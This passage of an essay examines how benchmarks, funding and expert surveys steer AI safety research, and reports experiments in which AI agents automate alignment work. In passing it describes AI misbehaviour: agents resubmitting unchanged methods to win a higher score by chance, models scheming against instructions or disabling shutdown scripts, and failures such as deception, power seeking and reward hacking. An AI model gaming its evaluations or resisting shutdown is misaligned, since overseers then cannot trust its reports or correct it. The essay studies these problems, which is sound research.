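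In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods. DARPA chose the problem, divided it into tasks and set the metric. One researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but money was scarce and researchers took part.

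The first contest, in 1987, was between a Carnegie Mellon University system that used hand-written rules and a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN unexpectedly won by a narrow margin, and the statistical approach won by a wide margin the following year, when five more teams took part. Benchmarks then spread to other parts of AI, including some where DARPA was not involved. Eventually, the main machine learning conferences came close to requiring a record score for publication.

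DARPA's speech transcription contest supports the claim that researchers respond to funding and benchmarks, since DARPA did not start it in response to existing enthusiasm among speech researchers for measuring accuracy. However, the contest both offered money for accurate transcription and showed that statistical methods were better at it. Researchers who switched to those methods may have wanted the grant, or the evidence may have persuaded them. Computers were also becoming fast enough to make statistical methods practical.

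*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates benchmarks to the late 1950s, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, helped make them standard by setting up a public collection of datasets. DARPA's contribution was to attach grants to benchmark scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the spread of DARPA's contest format to the agency's authority and resources.

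### Crowding around a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how far machine learning researchers rely on the same datasets. They used records of 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or analysing the sentiment of a text. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If papers use one of a task's four datasets 70 times and the other three 10 times each, the coefficient is 0.6 with the study's correction for small samples.

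That was the median for a task in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.11 from 2015 to 2020, with a smaller rise in language research. Datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers seem to choose datasets for convenience and prestige as well as fit. They created many new datasets for their own tasks but often used established ones made for other tasks. Only 7.5 percent of papers on generating images tested their methods on data made for that purpose. Path dependence would predict this, since a well-known dataset has published scores to beat and reviewers recognise it.

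The study covers machine learning in general and measures concentration within each task, so it can't show that a benchmark drew researchers from one task to another. Some concentration is also useful, because researchers can compare methods only if they test them on the same data.

Agent safety has the opposite problem, in that its benchmarks are too varied for results to be compared easily. Of the 40 benchmarks, 12 measure how often attacks succeed, but the rest use many different metrics. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks. This would make progress easier to see, but if safety researchers behave like those in the dataset study, they might then neglect whatever the set leaves out.

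### Ideas whose value shows only later

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark culture deprives potentially valuable ideas of support. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means that a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors later became part of the ear. A similar example in AI is the graphics chip, which engineers designed to draw images and researchers later used to train neural networks.

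An idea can find a second use only if someone keeps working on it until then. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this harder, because a new approach has to compete with methods that other people have spent years tuning. A researcher may need to invent the approach and rebuild much of the supporting software before it gets a respectable score, so many will improve an existing method instead. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, in a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), similarly argues that improving proven methods is the safest choice if only record scores lead to prestigious publications.

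Their main example is neural networks. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, another method, support vector machines, did better on the benchmarks of the time, and most of the field moved to it. Neural networks survived because a few researchers kept working on them, and they now underlie nearly all advanced AI. Similarly, the LSTM, a network design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, attracted little attention for about a decade before it became the basis of widely used voice assistants.

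These cases show that benchmarks can be a poor guide to what will work later, but they are weaker evidence that benchmarks held back progress. Neural networks needed more data and faster chips than anyone had in 2000, so researchers who left the field may have been right about what they could achieve at the time. Lotfi and colleagues also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a way to train image generators. The paper did not claim better results than existing methods and one reviewer had doubts, but the conference accepted it, which suggests that reviewers could still accept work for reasons other than its benchmark scores.

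All these ideas eventually succeeded, and nobody can list the ones that disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues accept that this makes the loss of ideas impossible to observe directly. They compare it to the loss of species, which people try to prevent without knowing which species will prove essential. They also cite Klinger and colleagues, who found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing and that companies' research was narrower than universities'. Benchmarks may have contributed to this, but so may the cost of computing and the success of a few methods.

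### Why the argument may be stronger for safety

The argument about lost ideas applies to any field with benchmarks, but Lotfi and colleagues add one that is specific to safety. Whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe depends partly on standards that people have to agree on, whereas whether a machine can play Go or recognise a bird has a correct answer that does not depend on who is judging. Decades of experience in capability research have also shown that better scores usually go with real progress. Lotfi and colleagues say nobody has yet shown this for safety, so researchers could settle on the wrong measures before they know what they need to measure.

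The contrast is overstated for some safety problems. Whether an agent disabled its own shutdown script is a matter of fact, like who won a game of Go. But researchers don't know whether an agent that passes a shutdown test in a sandbox would also accept shutdown when it had real power and a reason to resist. Unlike cancer researchers, they have no later outcomes to check the test against, so the link between scores and progress is unproven even when everyone agrees on what happened in the test.

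Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that better measurement might be the answer, since training on human feedback, a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions, succeeded because researchers could evaluate it. They agree that safety needs metrics, and object only to making a metric the main way to select research before anyone has checked that it tracks the goal. For someone deciding which projects to fund, this means treating a benchmark score as one piece of evidence.

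Another objection is that leading AI companies have the money to explore without worrying about benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues reply that a few companies would then decide which questions to explore, and might underinvest in those whose answers mainly benefit everyone else. This is the externality argument from the economics of innovation, and it is plausible for safety problems whose solutions don't help sell products.

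Lotfi and colleagues also argue that the field loses only some efficiency if they are wrong, but may be missing what it needs most if they are right. This understates the harm of being wrong. If advanced AI arrives soon, spending a year of researchers' time on ideas that produce nothing useful could be a serious loss, particularly if a measurable method would have reduced the danger in the meantime.

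### The case for shared tests

Supporters of benchmarks point to how fast AI has improved. The statistician David Donoho, as Lotfi and colleagues summarise his argument, attributes this speed to what he calls frictionless reproducibility. When researchers share data and code and compete on the same task, anyone can check a result within hours and start improving on it. In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers argued for years about which approach was best without a shared way to find out. Koch and Peterson worry about how narrow the field has become, but even they think its greatest progress came largely because it accepted outside goals and narrow measures.

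Shared tests can also help outsiders. A researcher without a famous supervisor can show that a method works by beating the best score. Rich institutions pay to collect and label the data, and everyone else can use it. For example, BBN won in 1987 with an approach that experts had a low opinion of and might have rejected in an ordinary grant review.

Benchmarks do less to bring new people into a field when a good score requires expensive computing, as it often does in capability research. They may do more in safety, where a student can test a new jailbreak on a commercial chatbot for a few dollars. If so, benchmarks add researchers to the safety field as well as influencing what they work on, and the crowding around measurable problems may draw fewer people away from neglected ones than it seems to.

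Benchmarks may have helped push neural networks aside around 2000 and then brought them back. The best-known benchmark success is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with an annual contest from 2010 to 2017 to identify what they showed. A neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that neural networks had a bad reputation, and that it took striking results on a benchmark people understood to change minds. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to adopt them without that benchmark.

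Lotfi and colleagues answer that a benchmark can only select from ideas that already exist, and that someone had to keep neural network research going until 2012. Both points can be true. In a commentary on Donoho's article, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht wrote that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". By hill climbing he means making many small improvements that each raise the score. This works very well once a field has a good measure, but it can't help a researcher who is still working out what to measure.

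### Whether interest or the benchmark came first

If benchmarks change what people study, research on a problem should grow faster after a benchmark appears than it would have without one. ImageNet shows why this is hard to test. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning, because AlexNet's result came out in December 2012. By then the ImageNet contest had been running for about two years. The benchmark made the result possible, but the shift seems to have followed the news that a method worked. This timing fits the explanation that researchers go where progress is possible at least as well as the explanation that they chase scores.

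In at least two cases in agent safety, researchers seem to have built benchmarks for problems that others had already made prominent. Researchers described planted instructions as an attack in 2023, and the benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo followed in 2024. In 2024, researchers also reported experiments in which AI models schemed against their instructions, and the six benchmarks on autonomy and control came out over the next two years.

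This weakens the idea that benchmarks decide which problems first get attention. But a benchmark could still attract a second, larger group of researchers who want a ready-made score to improve. Suppose there were 10 papers on scheming in the year before a benchmark appeared, 20 the next year and 40 the year after. If the number had already been doubling every year, the benchmark would have made no visible difference, but if it had been steady at 10, the benchmark would be a plausible cause of the growth.

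A comparison with similar problems that got their benchmarks later would help to separate the effect of a benchmark from the effect of a problem's importance. It would work best if the benchmarks' timing depended on something unrelated to the problems. The machine learning conference NeurIPS may provide such a case. By 2021 it had opened a separate track for papers that introduce datasets and benchmarks, which made building a benchmark for any problem more rewarding without making any problem more important. An economist could check whether safety problems that are easy to score then gained researchers faster than those that are hard to score. The first year or so of data would be the most informative, because ChatGPT appeared soon afterwards and changed the field in other ways.

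## Researchers' arguments and expert rankings of priorities

Records of papers and benchmarks show what researchers worked on, but not whether they chose the right problems. Some safety researchers have argued for years that most of their colleagues work on the wrong ones. These critics know the field well, though most of them also favour a particular problem.

### Wentworth's streetlight charge

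In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk under the streetlight. He argues that most of them work on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He attributes this more to who stays in the field than to the pull of existing data, which the streetlight experiment described earlier tested.

He imagines two graduates who each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and receives more funding. Funders can easily see that Bob has results, but not whether those results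 make a catastrophe less likely.

This could concentrate a field even if nobody chose a topic for the money. As an invented example, suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and each year 30 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second continue. After two years, four or five people are left on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one, so about 88 percent of those remaining work on the easy problem.

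Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, that researchers avoid problems they see no way to start on. A researcher might notice that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, not know where to begin, and return to something easier. The researcher justifies the choice later, for instance by saying that the easier work will help with near-term systems. Wentworth argues that AI companies also select among ideas, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first will prefer a safety adviser whose theory permits it.

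He mainly blames recruitment. In his account, most newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He describes them as typical science undergraduates who lack the technical knowledge to make progress on the hardest problems. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

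The essay explains how misallocation could arise but does not show that it has. Wentworth assumes that most researchers work on the wrong problems, and he accepts that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. His evidence that physicists would do better is mostly his impression of people he met, including those at a theory conference. MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, disputed his account of recruitment, replying that only about a fifth of its recent participants had been undergraduates.

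Whether a problem is orphaned depends on Δp, how much ten more researchers would improve the chance of solving it. If Wentworth is right about skills, Δp depends on who those ten are. It might be close to zero for ten typical graduates and much higher for ten physicists. Bob would then be right to stay where he is, and the field's mistake would be recruiting the wrong people.

### Soares on the hard parts

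Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that began working on alignment long before the current AI companies existed, had made a similar complaint in 2022. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, Soares says that almost nobody works on the technical problems he considers unavoidable. He names three:

- Capabilities may generalise further than alignment. A system could become very good at tasks unlike those in its training while the good behaviour it learned in training breaks down. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".
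- Nobody knows how to direct a highly capable system at a goal of the designer's choosing.
- Nobody knows how to make such a system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

His analogy for the sharp left turn is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, and left them with a taste for sex and food. Once humans were intelligent enough to understand this, they did not adopt having more surviving offspring as their goal, and they invented contraception.

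A thought experiment combines the three problems. Someone asks an AI system to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Making the strawberries identical requires great capability, doing this task rather than another requires direction, and stopping afterwards suggests corrigibility.

In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, Soares reviews about a dozen proposals and concludes that most of them assume the hard parts don't exist or try to avoid them. He considers the problem no harder than others that science has solved, but predicts "death by problem not assailed". The few exceptions he mentions include some theoretical work by perhaps three to six people at his own institute. He would expect that work to take a century at its current pace, but thinks fifty people might find a way to approach the problem.

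Soares is claiming that the hard parts are orphaned. He thinks every workable plan needs a solution to them, which makes V enormous, and Δp is small but not negligible. A survey by Arb Research offers some independent support. Among the core problems that research agendas could help to solve, Arb Research counts 24 agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 on corrigibility. Soares thinks that deciding what goal to give an AI is easier than getting it to pursue any chosen goal. The agenda counts are a weak measure of effort, though, because an agenda can have two researchers or two hundred.

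His estimate of the effort is also out of date, since Resolution alone now plans to hire 40 to 80 people for work that includes alignment theory. V is harder to check because Soares expects little further warning before the sharp left turn and says that good behaviour in today's models would not reassure him. A funder who doubts the danger may therefore have no way to find out in time whether it is real.

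### Easy problems as a source of tools

Defenders of incremental research reply that work on easy problems produces the tools for hard ones. ChatGPT was GPT-3 with further training, GPT-3 was a larger GPT-2, and GPT-2 used a network design that grew out of work on machine translation. Researchers could not have built ChatGPT by working on it directly in 2014, because most of the work it depended on had not been done. By the same reasoning, a hard alignment problem that nobody yet knows how to start on isn't orphaned yet, even if it is important.

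This is a good reason not to move everyone to the hardest problems, but only if tools developed on easier problems also work on the hardest ones. Rob Bensinger, who helped write Soares's essays, compares the difference between making today's image classifiers cautious and making advanced AI safe to the difference between building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Capabilities researchers could also see at each step whether the new system worked better, and they had no deadline. Someone who improves a chatbot's refusals doesn't know whether the method will help with a system that resists shutdown.

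### Disagreement about the bottleneck

Another reply is that nobody knows which problem is the bottleneck. Theorists have published different lists of the hard parts, and a researcher who commits to one could spend a decade on the wrong question. A critical review printed with Wentworth's essay says that in much of what he calls streetlighting, researchers are correctly prioritising problems by tractability.

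Uncertainty lowers the expected value of every candidate problem, but it is also a reason to spread researchers among them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Soares has found the bottleneck and a 90 percent chance that it is among the problems most people now study. If every doubling of the researchers on the right problem improves the chance of success by the same amount, the best plan puts 10 percent of researchers on Soares's problem. Agent foundations, the area in Silva's count closest to that problem, accounted for 0.6 percent of safety papers in 2025.

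The assumption about doubling favours small areas, because it makes the first few researchers very productive. If nobody can yet make progress on a problem, the best number of researchers for it could be zero. So disagreement about the bottleneck is a weak defence of the present allocation unless there is also evidence that the neglected problem is intractable.

### Interpretability as a popular hard problem

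Interpretability has more papers than any other safety area, yet Soares endorses it and wants even more work on it. If people understood an advanced system's internal reasoning well enough, they might be able to redirect it. Soares's support is a strong objection to the idea that popularity is a sign of an easy problem.

But researchers in a popular area may still be working on its easier questions. Soares thinks most interpretability researchers aim for much less than the understanding he has in mind. Arb Research describes a newer approach called pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to specific safety problems and tests them on proxy tasks, instead of trying to understand everything a model does. It appeals to researchers partly because its effects are immediate and measurable. Researchers could therefore neglect the goal of fully understanding a model even within the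 most crowded area, although the simpler tools may prevent more harm in the next few years.

### Feedback from present systems

The last argument for experimenting on present systems is that experiments correct researchers' mistakes, while theory can go wrong for years unnoticed. Some early alignment theory assumed an AI with unlimited computing power, or one with a clear boundary between its own reasoning and the outside world. Critics of that theory think the field made real progress only when researchers began to experiment on actual models.

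Theorists can fairly reply that every mathematical science uses idealised assumptions. Soares replies that today's feedback may be about the wrong thing. He imagines a company that trains a system to let certain characters remove it from a video game. The training works and the company concludes that alignment is easy, but the lesson no longer holds once the system becomes far more capable.

Feedback increases Δp for problems that today's models already have, so this reply supports the rival explanation that researchers go where progress is possible. The reply is less convincing for failures that might appear only in later systems. Soares and his critics disagree mainly about whether such failures will differ in kind from present ones, and a funder who is unsure has reason to pay for both theory and experiments.

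### Problems that company leaders can't see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, proposes another test of which problems are worth working on, based on whether company leaders and policymakers understand them. He calls a problem legible if they do. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem remains open. In his view, solving such a problem has little value because it removes an obstacle to deployment, and it could even do harm by bringing advanced AI forward. Leaders may, however, deploy a system with an illegible problem because they don't know that a problem remains.

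His example in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* is whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy, which he considers neglected because so few people see it as a problem. His argument assumes that leaders will wait for solutions, but they often haven't. For example, companies released chatbots when jailbreaks were well known and had no reliable fix. Adding ten researchers to a legible problem can therefore still prevent harm, though probably less than a simple estimate suggests if the companies would have solved it later anyway.

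### A survey of 53 experts

All these arguments depend heavily on the judgement of a few people. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked a larger group to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 responded. About half of the respondents were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at non-profits.

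Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with two statements about areas within them. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". Multiplying the two average ratings gives a score out of 25. The table shows the top five and bottom five of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank.

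| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
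| 5 | Tests of cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | 4 |
| 72 | Control theory (the engineering of self-correcting systems) applied to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.0 | 10–11 |
| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.0 | 3–4 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 75 | How training methods favour some solutions over others | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.2 | 3 |
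| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.7 | 3 |

The samples are tiny. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth place. Broader patterns are more informative, such as the high rankings of tests and monitoring and the low rankings of theory. However, the three lowest areas cover the general theory of neural networks, not the alignment theory that Wentworth and Soares want. Two topics closer to that theory, decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about), ranked 53rd and 59th, with 10 and 11 raters.

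On average, the raters saw little difference between the two problems in Wentworth's example. Alice's problem, which Wentworth calls hard, is eliciting latent knowledge, and it scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Bob's problem, which he calls easy, is debate, and it scored 4.10 and 3.50.

However, the wording of the questions weakens his case. The tractability statement is about measurable progress within two years, so an expert who expected great but unmeasurable progress would have to give a low rating. The importance statement doesn't distinguish a disaster that kills 100 people from one that kills everyone. A rating of 5 also doesn't mean five times as much harm prevented as a rating of 1, so the score only resembles V × Δp. A problem could be a thousand times as important as another and score only slightly higher.

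Some of the areas rated most important had low tractability. Access control, which limits who can use a system and how, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and protecting the AI supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues think these security problems need larger and longer programmes than the one experts were asked about, so for these problems the obstacle may be the size of the grant rather than a lack of ideas.

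### Experts who rate their own field

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and told them to skip areas they didn't know. The raters therefore understood the work, but many were probably judging their own field. Even honest raters may favor their own field, because people are more likely to work on problems they think are important and solvable.

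A small bias could change the ranking a lot. Suppose two areas each deserve a 4 on both scales, but the raters of one add half a point to each rating out of enthusiasm. That area would score 20.25 and rank second, while the other would score 16 and rank 19th. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that asking everyone about their own field would spread the bias evenly, but they could not check this because the survey was anonymous.

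The bias makes low ratings more believable than high ones. If the people who rated control theory work on it, they had reason to rate it generously, yet they gave it only 2.60 for tractability. Because of the bias, we should also not read too much into the finding that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales.

The survey also leaves 29 areas unranked because they received too few ratings. These areas include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and every area of fairness, privacy and ethics. A problem with no researchers has nobody to rate it, so a survey of this kind may miss the most neglected problems.

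### Comparing rankings with effort

The next table sets six areas from the survey against Silva's count of conference papers from 2020 to 2025. The categories match only roughly.

| Area in the survey | Rank out of 76 | Nearest area in Silva's count | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests | 2 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4 | Monitoring; control | 20 |
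| Multi-agent security | 8 | Multi-agent safety | 19 |
| Defence against jailbreaks and planted instructions | 51 | Red-teaming | 422 |
| Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 60 | Interpretability | 761 |
| Training on feedback from AI systems | 69 | Alignment training | 398 |

Researchers seem to publish most in the areas that experts consider least promising. We should partly expect this if experts correctly answered the question about an *extra* $10 million, because more money adds less to an area that already has plenty. But each large category also contains work that experts rated more highly. For example, validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th.

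Weapons tests are probably less neglected than they look, because counts of conference papers miss much of the work on dangerous capabilities. Arb Research lists 6 papers on weapons tests and 34 on capability tests in general, but Anthropic says tests in such sensitive areas should take place in secure laboratories in coordination with governments.

Oversight of agents also has more backing than one would expect from its paper count, through Redwood Research's grant and, according to Irving, monitoring work at the leading companies. Its high rank is better supported than most because nine raters assessed it, but the rank isn't good evidence of neglect in 2026.

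Of the three, multi-agent safety is the best candidate for an orphaned problem. O'Brien and colleagues report that every area in their multi-agent category ranked in the top 30, and the few available measures of effort are low. Arb Research estimates that its nearest agenda has 10 to 15 full-time staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety as a whole at about 600 people, so the share would be around 2 percent. The two estimates use different definitions, and other agendas include some multi-agent work, so the true share could be a few times higher, but that would still be small.

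Even here the ranking is fragile. Two closely related areas outside the multi-agent category, both about designing incentives for groups of agents, ranked only 56th and 64th. Experts may think incentives are the wrong approach, or the four or five people who rated those areas may have been less enthusiastic than the five to seven who rated the others. New benchmarks for interacting agents suggest that researchers have begun to respond since the survey.

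### Priority lists from companies and governments

Published priority lists reflect more people's views but rarely rank the problems. Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important, then grouped the answers. It calls the result a tasting menu rather than a complete list, and says it would like to see progress on many of the items but can't invest in them itself. The list is therefore useful evidence of gaps, but only those that people inside one company can see.

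Several of those gaps are in popular areas. Anthropic says researchers have done too little on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and on defences that adapt to an attacker's earlier attempts. It also knows of no work on automatically detecting inputs that a strong model understands and a weaker one doesn't. Researchers could test all of these on current models, so they don't take up every problem that is easy to measure.

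In 2026, the Singapore Consensus by Casper and Mindermann added priorities in response to events of the previous year, including the growing misuse of AI, the safety of models that anyone can download and modify, and systems that can evade human oversight. It also made society's resilience to failures and misuse a main area of research. These changes suggest that experts redirect their attention as evidence of harm appears, which helps more with present dangers than with those that have not yet caused damage.

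Casper and Mindermann say the science of preventing AI from producing sexual images of children is already fairly mature. The main need is for companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that others can't easily remove. Such a problem can be extremely important without being an orphaned research problem, because more researchers would help less than wider use of existing methods.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary of a paper written with the research organisation RAND and others, separates the most important priorities from the most cost-effective. More than 20 experts contributed. The most cost-effective priorities were basic shared tools, such as common assessment methods and procedures for responding to incidents. The most important tended to require government action or deep technical research, and many were among the hardest to carry out. This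 agrees with the security results in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. A funder who wants the most progress per dollar may therefore reasonably fund different work from one who wants to solve the largest problem.

### How far the experts agree

Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on research priorities across companies and countries. But their list is long, and experts can more easily agree that dozens of problems matter than agree on which ones researchers should leave to work on others.

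The survey measures disagreement by the variance of the ratings, which is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and about 4 if half give a 1 and half give a 5. The variance, averaged over importance and tractability, was only 0.29 for detecting hidden capabilities, which 16 people rated, and 0.34 for multi-agent security. Four of the five areas with the most agreement were about testing, monitoring or detection. The fifth was multi-agent security, which O'Brien and colleagues place in the same group.

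Experts may agree about such work because its value is clear, or because its goals are easy to describe. They disagreed far more about building AI systems whose safety can be verified (a variance of 2.80 among 12 raters) and about analysis of features and circuits (2.56). The low rank of features and circuits work is therefore an average of sharply opposed opinions, and a funder who cut support because of it would be accepting the sceptics' view without knowing their reasons.

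## Experiments with AI systems that do safety research

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves. They propose a method, run the experiment, look at the result and try again. Because they need a clear result to learn from, they will probably help most with problems where there is already a way to score attempts. In Acemoglu's model, this would correspond to higher research productivity, η, in only one of the two sectors.

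In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a common stand-in for scalable oversight. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. As in the earlier experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-2, a high score does not show whether the methods would help people supervise a superhuman system.

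### Ten failures with benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failures to fix in small open models. Each failure had several benchmarks that determined the agents' score and one that the agents never saw.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Benchmarks that set the score | Hidden benchmark |
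|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Planted instructions | Obeys commands hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
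| Deception | Says what it knows is false under pressure | MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Stories with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Questions on European privacy law |
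| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | Tests with a visible score or an editable marking scheme | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, AbstentionBench, a calibration test | Science questions |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, chose one to try, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

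The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one.

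For all ten failures, the agents' best methods raised scores on the hidden benchmark as well as on the ones they were working on, and the gains held on larger models. Most also reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke another. Together, these results are much better evidence than a high benchmark score alone. But the check for lost capability could miss a drop of around 11 points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them.

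In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65 percent on a Petri test of the ten failures, while the released model scored 72 percent. Alignment training has more staff than any other agenda in Arb Research's survey, so even partial automation could free many people for other work. But the test covers only these ten failures, and production training also serves other purposes.

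### Agents and experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, and one human idea cost up to $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the computing needed for training.

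The contest was uneven because the humans could not revise the idea they submitted, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

In another test, they gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Both could read published research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are worthless. It does suggest that an expert adds little by choosing the starting point for a problem that already has good benchmarks, and might do more good on a problem without them.

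The agents also concentrated on familiar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer some answers over others. Chen and colleagues attribute this concentration, a form of path dependence, to the dominant literature. The agents explored more widely when Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel. The benchmark scores were then as good or better, but the Petri results improved for power seeking and got worse for sycophancy.

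### Failures without a score

These ten failures were favourable cases because Chen and colleagues chose widely studied ones and required each benchmark to run in about 30 minutes and leave clear room for improvement. They warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to test, so agents have nothing to optimise. Other failures may appear only after a system has worked on a task for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

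They suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of systems, and finding better ways to estimate very rare failures. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Such a tool could quickly move a problem from the unscored group to the scored one, but someone would first have to notice the failure.

Using agents to research a problem that nobody can score may be worse than leaving it alone. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents detect, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. Research that can be scored also needs checks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, monitoring of 1,601 methods caught 39 cases of cheating, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method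 to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Judging research proposals

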